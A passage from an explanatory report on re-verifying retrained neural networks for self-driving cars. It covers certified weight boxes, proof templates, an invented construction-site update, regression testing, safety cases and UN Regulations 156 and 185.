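| Last only | New proof | 11.40 s | 94.4% |
| Last only | Old input splits, recomputing only the last layer | 0.47 s | 93.7% |
| Last only | All of these methods together | 0.12 s | 93.7% |

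For an image classifier whose weights changed in the same gradual way, the old splits and interval weights together cut the time from 74.8 to 7.8 seconds.

These results are better suited to a network that learns continuously than to one that engineers retrain before a release. A fine-tuning run can take thousands of steps, and an interval sized for a few steps may not contain the final weights. Wider intervals would contain them, but would also make the proof more likely to fail.

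### Keeping an update inside a certified region

Engineers can also restrict the retraining so that the weights never leave a region they have already checked. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a large region that gives training as much freedom as possible. If $\theta$ stands for the network's current weights and $\phi$ measures the error on an input $x$ with label $y$, the region $T$ has to contain $\theta$ and satisfy

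$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta \qquad \text{for every } \theta' \in T.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all inputs of the earlier task, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable average. In the experiments, $\phi$ was one minus the accuracy. A region that contains only the current weights always works if the network's average is already at most $\delta$, but it allows no updates.

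Finding the largest region is intractable if it can have any shape, so the researchers use a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Suppose a network has one weight, currently 1, and is tested on three images. It classifies the first correctly for weights from 0.4 to 3, the second from 0.4 to 2, and the third from 0.4 to 1.3. If all three answers must be right, the largest region is $[0.4, 1.3]$. If two out of three are enough, it grows to $[0.4, 2]$.

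For a real network, the search alternates between enlarging the box and enforcing the limit on the error. It looks for a box that makes

$$\text{size}(T) + \lambda\left(\delta - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{\phi}(T, x_i, y_i)\right)$$

large. Here $\bar{\phi}$ is an upper bound on the error for any weights in the box, which interval arithmetic provides. When the average bound over the $N$ images exceeds $\delta$, the factor $\lambda$ increases and pushes the box to shrink. Because accuracy changes in jumps, the search uses a smooth substitute. A final check then computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the finished box.

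During retraining, the software moves any weight that leaves the box back to the nearest limit. If a training step would change the weight in the example to 2.3, the software sets it to 2. This works with any training method and any new data. If the network learns several tasks in turn, the weights must stay inside the box for each earlier task.

A smaller box is often more useful than the largest one, because the search tends to widen the limits for weights that hardly affect the output and leave the important weights almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and choose one when the new data arrive, for example the one that gives the best results on those data.

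A guarantee can leave a network too little freedom to learn. In one test, a small network learned handwritten digits two at a time and had to tell all of them apart. With a plain box limiting its weights, it reached 20% accuracy on the second pair. Using some data from that pair to decide which weights needed room to change raised accuracy to 73%, though results varied widely between runs.

Elsewhere the method was generally competitive with ordinary ways of preserving old skills, and it also guaranteed a minimum level of those skills. But the photo tests changed only the final layer after the first task, and the text tests trained only a single linear layer on top of frozen features. The evidence for updating several layers comes mainly from the small digit network. In deeper networks, interval bounds become loose, and the early layers may have so little room to change that they are effectively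 frozen.

The guarantee also depends on the number of test images. The average over a sample may be better than the true average, so the sample has to pass a stricter limit. For errors between 0 and 1, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtract

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

from $\delta$, where $\beta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 images and $\beta = 0.05$, the correction is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an average error of at most 5%, the bound on the sample must therefore be at most 1.1%. With 10,000 images, 3.8% is enough. The images have to be independent, and engineers must not have used them to choose the box.

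For driving, the main weakness is that the guarantee covers average performance, not every input. In the one-weight example, the larger region gives no guarantee for the third image. If right-hand bends make up 5% of images, a network could get all of them wrong and still have an average error of 5%. Such a box can protect a network's general accuracy, but it can't replace a proof that no right bend leads to "far left".

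In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) remove the averaging for problems with a limited number of situations. They train control policies in small grid worlds, such as a frozen lake with holes in the ice. They list every position in which some move is unsafe, and every policy in the certified region must choose a safe move in each. Training on a new task then can't undo the safe behaviour. The method doesn't transfer directly to driving, because nobody can list all the images that a car's camera might record.

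A driving version could use the recorded feature set instead of a list. Engineers would use interval weights, which let the tail's weights vary within a box, and let its features vary within the recorded set. They would then prove that no combination of weights and features gives a forbidden output. The search by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues could help choose the intervals. The bounds would be looser than if only the weights or only the features varied, so this method is most promising for short tails.

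### When proof templates save time

Proof templates are stored regions that engineers enlarge in advance, like those of Fischer and colleagues, so that more new input sets fit. Everything depends on how often they do, and Das and colleagues give a formula for the speed-up:

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + c - \rho\,\frac{L - k}{L}}$$

The network has $L$ layers, the template is at layer $k$, and $\rho$ is the share of input sets that fit. The overhead $c$ is the time spent building the templates and comparing input sets with them, as a fraction of the normal verification time. The formula assumes every layer takes equally long.

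For a network with 7 layers, a template at layer 2 and an overhead of 0.05, a match rate of 60% gives

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + 0.05 - 0.6 \cdot \frac{5}{7}} \approx 1.61.$$

With a match rate of 5%, the speedup factor is 0.99, a slight slowdown. The method breaks even at a match rate of 7%. At layer 6, even a match rate of 100% would give a speedup factor of only 1.10.

The number of input sets also matters, because the time spent building the template is spread across them. Suppose building a template takes as long as verifying one input set. With only one input set, $c$ is then at least 1, and verification would be slower even if a match at layer 2 were guaranteed, with a speed-up of at most 0.78. Das and colleagues used up to 75,000 input sets per image. A template might help an engineer who has drawn separate boxes around hundreds of groups of images, but it is no use for checking one property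 on one recorded feature set.

A high match rate generally requires the input sets to leave the same ReLUs undecided, meaning able to switch between active and inactive. Suppose ten input sets each leave 10 of a layer's 200 neurons undecided. A template for all ten sets needs only 10 undecided neurons if they are always the same ones, but 100, probably too many for a proof, if they are different each time. But sharing stable neurons is not enough on its own. In some photo classifiers, the input sets shared most of their stable neurons in the early layers but still rarely fitted the template, because their ranges were too different.

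Das and colleagues' tool FastCert uses the trial run to choose the layers. For each image, the trial run tests 200 sample input sets with one, two or four templates at each promising layer. FastCert then uses templates only where the formula predicts a gain. Across 48 comparisons on digit and photo classifiers, it was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template-reuse method, which always used the same layers. Where templates couldn't help, FastCert lost an average of 1.6% of the running time, compared with 10.1% for the earlier method.

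Each of these tests used a single fixed network. After retraining, engineers must prove each template again from the new weights before using it.

### Which method suits which update

It makes sense to time a new proof first, since these methods are worth setting up only if the proof takes hours or engineers retrain the network often.

If only the last layer has changed, the simplest method is to store the region for the layer before it and recompute the output from there, as Wei and Liu do. Engineers can also work out in advance how much the last layer may change. A theorem by Ugare and colleagues guarantees that the old split tree still proves the property if the size of the change, the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes, is at most

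$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\|C\| \cdot \eta}.$$

The margin is the distance between the proved bound and the limit, $\|C\|$ is 1 for a limit on a single output, and $\eta$ is the largest possible Euclidean norm of the vector of values entering the last layer. With a margin of 0.2 and 16 neurons whose values lie between 0 and 1, $\eta$ is at most 4 and the permitted change is 0.05. If all 16 weights change equally, each can move by 0.0125. With 4,096 neurons, each could move by only about 0.00005, so it is better to recompute the output for wide layers.

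After a small update of all the tail's weights, engineers can first compare the new weights with any intervals they have already proved. If the weights lie outside those intervals, they can then try the layer-by-layer checks of Cheng and Yan. IVAN is the best choice for a property that needed many case splits, especially if the update only rounds the weights to fewer bits. When the weights have changed by 5% or more, it is safer to run IVAN and a new proof in parallel and stop when either finishes. Certified weight regions are a useful addition here for preventing retraining from damaging the network's general accuracy.

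A new architecture rules out nearly all reuse. Split trees, weight intervals and templates all refer to particular neurons, which may have no counterpart in the new network. But if engineers replace only the tail, the evidence at the cut layer remains valid, as it does after retraining only the tail. The solver must start again, but stored conflicts can speed it up if it has to split the feature set. If engineers replace the earlier layers and keep the tail, they need the same checks as after retraining those layers.

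## Deciding whether a retrained network may be released

A manufacturer needs more than a repeated proof before it sends new weights to customers' cars. Retraining can change the network's output on every road, while the proof covers one property in one kind of scene. A workable order for the release decision is:

1. Record exactly what changed.
2. Find out which earlier evidence no longer applies.
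3. Verify the property again.
4. Rebuild the runtime monitor to match the new proof.
5. Run regression drives, which repeat old tests to see whether the update has broken anything.
6. Update the safety case, the written argument that the system is acceptably safe.
7. Approve the update or reject it.

### An invented update

Suppose cars drive themselves on motorways using a network that outputs the next waypoint. Engineers have proved that version 7 of the network never puts the waypoint 2 metres or more to the left on a right-hand bend, provided the characterizer recognises the bend and the cut-layer values stay inside the recorded feature set. At a construction site, temporary yellow markings lead traffic to the right while the old white lines continue straight. The monitor issues a warning there, and each car slows down and prompts its driver to take over.

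The engineers collect images from 100 construction sites with right-hand bends and set 40 of the sites aside for testing. They split the images by site, not by frame, because neighbouring frames look alike. At 5 of the other 60 sites, version 7 follows the white lines and puts the waypoint more than 2 metres to the left. The engineers therefore retrain the tail and freeze everything before it, which produces version 8. Retraining only the tail can work only if the cut-layer values still distinguish yellow lines from white ones.

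### What changed, and which evidence lapses

The record should identify the network by a hash, a short code computed from the weights that almost certainly changes if any weight does. The hash must come from the file the manufacturer ships, after any rounding of the weights for the car's computer. The record must also include the training images, the retrained layers and any change to the controller, the monitor or the ODD.

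The ODD entry can change how much verification an update needs. In this example, construction sites were always part of the ODD, so version 8 corrects a fault. If they had been outside it, the update would give the car a new ability, and the engineers would need evidence about workers on the road, narrowed lanes and other features of construction sites, as well as right-hand bends.

Because the early layers are frozen, the characterizer and the feature set remain valid for the old images. The proof for the tail and the results of earlier drives no longer apply. Nobody has tested the characterizer at construction sites either, though the retraining didn't cause that gap. If the 40 test sites are a random sample and the characterizer recognises the bend in every image from them, it could still fail at up to about 7% of construction sites (with 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% would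 take about 300 sites without a failure.

### The new proof and the new monitor

The construction images push some features outside their recorded ranges, so the engineers keep the old box and add a second one around the new values. The tail of version 8 passes verification on the old box, but in the second box the solver finds feature values that put the waypoint 2.3 metres to the left. No recorded image comes close to these values, which combine the extremes of day and night images because the engineers had put both in the same box. The proof succeeds when they use separate boxes for day and night.

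Splitting the box was reasonable here, but engineers who keep splitting can prove almost anything. In the extreme case, every image has its own tiny box, and the proof shows little more than a test on the same images would. Setting a limit before verification starts, such as a minimum number of sites in each box, helps prevent this.

The monitor now accepts a frame whose values lie in any of the three boxes, so the engineers have to remeasure its false alarms and its warnings in unfamiliar scenes.

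The update also removes a protection, because the monitor no longer triggers at the construction site. The car now drives on where, with version 7, it slowed down and the driver took over. Version 8 therefore has to be at least as safe as that handover, which is a higher standard than improving on version 7's waypoints.

### Regression drives

The easiest test replays stored images through both versions of the network and compares their outputs. It is only a first check, because the outputs don't move the car. Guan and colleagues note that errors measured against logged trajectories often fail to capture collision avoidance, compliance with traffic rules or recovery from the system's own mistakes. The engineers therefore go on to test the network in closed-loop simulation, on a test track and on public roads.

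Averages can hide a serious regression. Suppose the engineers replay 200,000 stored images and the average error falls from 16 to 15 centimetres, but on 300 images from tunnels it rises from 15 to 60 centimetres. That rise adds less than a millimetre to the overall average, so the engineers will notice it only if they list results by type of road or look at the images on which the two versions differ most.

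In this example the engineers find it and reject version 8. They add tunnel images, retrain the tail and start again at step 1 with version 9. The 40 test sites are now slightly less useful because the engineers have seen results from them, which may have influenced the new version. The engineers should keep a few unused sites for the final candidate.

Road driving alone can't establish whether any version of the network may be released. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that, for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, showing an improvement at the 5% significance level would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100,000 kilometres a year, would need 66 years to cover that distance. Kilometres driven with an earlier version count towards a retrained one only if the engineers can argue that the two behave alike in the relevant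 situations.

### The safety case and the decision

A safety case links each claim to its evidence through an explicit argument. For version 9, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No recognised right bend leads to a waypoint 2 metres or more to the left while the features stay in the three boxes | Results of two independent verifiers for the shipped weights | Rounding, or an error shared by both tools |
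| The characterizer recognises right bends at construction sites | No failure at 40 test sites | A failure rate of up to about 7% of sites |
| The car responds safely when features leave the boxes | Monitor tests on the car's computer, followed by test drives | Scenes in which the response comes too late |
| The car stays in its lane at construction sites | Closed-loop simulation, track and road drives | Layouts and weather that nobody tested |
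| The update does no harm elsewhere | Comparison with version 7 by type of road | Situations missing from the stored drives |

The last column keeps readers from giving the first row too much weight. The first row contains the only mathematical proof, but the practical value of that proof depends on the second row.

People who did not train the network should make the decision, using limits they set before seeing the results. They might approve version 9 for a small part of the fleet first and keep version 7 ready. If the characterizer's possible 7% failure rate is too high, they can ask the engineers to cover more sites, or let the car continue to hand over control at construction sites.

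### What the update rules require

In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. UN Regulation No. 156 governs how manufacturers handle later software updates. Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, an online copy of the original text, defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change of configuration parameters. New network weights fit this definition.

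The manufacturer must have a process for determining which approved systems an update affects, which other systems depend on the updated one, and whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle. For version 9, it could hardly argue that all the old results still apply, because retraining the tail can change every waypoint. The manufacturer must also record the purpose of each update, whether it asked an authority for approval, and confirmation that the update passed "verification and validation procedures".

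Engineers commonly use "verification" for any check against requirements, including an ordinary test, and here it doesn't have to mean mathematical proof. The regulation requires the manufacturer to show that its procedures are appropriate but doesn't prescribe a method.

An authority certifies the manufacturer's update process for up to three years and does not necessarily examine every update. An update that affects a vehicle's approval may need an extension or a new approval, and the software then gets a new identification number. If an installation fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This rule does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive worse, so the manufacturer needs its own plan for withdrawing such an update.

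The UN vehicle forum has since considered a first series of amendments to the regulation, at its November 2025 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2025), and GlobalAutoRegs records their adoption. An April 2026 proposal for the accompanying non-mandatory guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), describes documentation, presentations and audits as ways to show compliance.

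A document on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes a retrained network as a new version of the system that needs renewed validation, verification and assessment before a controlled update under Regulation No. 156. It also rules out incremental training in the field for regulated safety systems, which excludes networks that keep learning in customers' cars. Some of the fastest re-verification methods work best on such networks.

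### The new rules for automated driving

In June 2026, the UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. One is a UN Regulation, which is binding in the countries that apply it and lets them recognise each other's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which a country must turn into national law before using it.

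The binding text, draft Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the treaty's parties have six months, until the end of January 2027, to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force the same day. China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

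Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that, shortly before the vote, the drafts required a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer does this with a safety management system, which covers how it develops and oversees the product, and a safety case, which the responsible authority or assessor reviews. The evidence is expected to include simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. After release, the manufacturer has to monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events.

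These rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within their ODD, even if a driver must take over on request, so they would cover the invented motorway car. A network that only helps an attentive driver steer falls under other rules, such as UN Regulation No. 171 on driver control assistance, which has its own chapter on system validation.

The United States does not adopt UN Regulations automatically, and according to Inside Global Tech it had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems in May 2026. In January, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, had asked for comments on a proposed global regulation. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the agency's notice, lists a valid safety case, the manufacturer's testing environment and monitoring after deployment among the regulation's main provisions.

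### Whether anyone requires a formal proof

The original Regulation No. 156 does not require formal proof, and neither Inside Global Tech nor NHTSA lists it among the main provisions for automated driving. A manufacturer could include a proof in its safety case as evidence alongside the required testing, but would then have to explain to the assessor why its characterizer and recorded feature set represent real roads.

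Three industry standards also shape such safety cases. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera network misreading a shadow. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers autonomous products as a whole. Ghalan and colleagues argue that all three are hard to apply to end-to-end networks because they rely on engineers being able to list the ways a system may fail. They say that developers usually respond with empirical methods and barely use formal verification for this purpose.

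### How developers validate retrained software

Ghalan and colleagues call current practice a test-and-patch cycle. Developers test the system, correct the failures they find, test again and assemble the results into a safety case. They do much of the testing in simulation. For rare conditions, they collect special datasets, for example in bad weather, or generate artificial images and add them to the training data. After a change, they have to repeat the test campaign.

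The construction-site update adds a proof and a monitor to the same cycle. Without them, the engineers would still collect images, retrain the network and drive the car, but would learn about an untested combination of conditions only if a simulation or a real car happened to encounter it.

Published results for end-to-end systems aren't enough to decide whether a retrained network may be released. Research papers often compare planned paths with recorded human ones, and Guan and colleagues conclude that such comparisons alone give limited evidence of safe driving. Newer benchmarks are closer to a release test because they use closed-loop simulation and include rare situations. But a benchmark score applies only to the version tested, so a manufacturer has to rerun the benchmark after retraining the network. Guan and colleagues also list safety assurance while driving as an open problem in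 the field.

### Whether a partial proof is worth adding

The main argument for a partial proof is that it covers inputs that never occurred in a test drive, such as combinations of feature values that none of the 100 sites produced. Proofs can also be quick to repeat. In the CARLA study, the calculation for the arterial road took minutes on one graphics processor. If a retrained network fails such a check, engineers can reject or examine it before paying for any test drives.

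A third party can also repeat the calculation, but Ghalan and colleagues point out that bound propagation needs the network's architecture and trained parameters, whereas a test drive needs only the car. A carmaker that buys its network from a supplier would therefore have to agree with the supplier in advance on access to these, or ask it for a result that an independent assessor has checked.

Besides computing time, verification requires labelled images and a characterizer for each road condition, and engineers have to maintain the boxes and investigate counterexamples that may never occur. Requiring a proof can also restrict the design, for example by favouring a small tail or frozen early layers. If these restrictions make the network drive worse, the requirement may reduce safety overall.

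The more serious objection is that the proof can create false confidence. Suppose the characterizer misses the bend at 7% of construction sites, and version 9 gives a dangerous waypoint at one in ten of those sites. The proof is still correct, but the car gets a dangerous waypoint at 7 of every 1,000 sites. A reviewer who reads "proved safe on right-hand bends" could easily overlook this, especially if the proof was a reason for shortening the test drives.

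Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, regard simulation and real-world testing as essential alongside formal verification. This combination is right for retrained driving networks today. A partial proof is worth adding when the tail is small and the property has a wide margin, because repeating the proof then takes little effort and can expose a bad update early. It should not replace any test drives until the engineers have tested its assumptions about as thoroughly as they would otherwise have tested the car. In the construction-site example, labelling another 260 sites would be a better use of the next month than proving a stricter limit for the waypoint.
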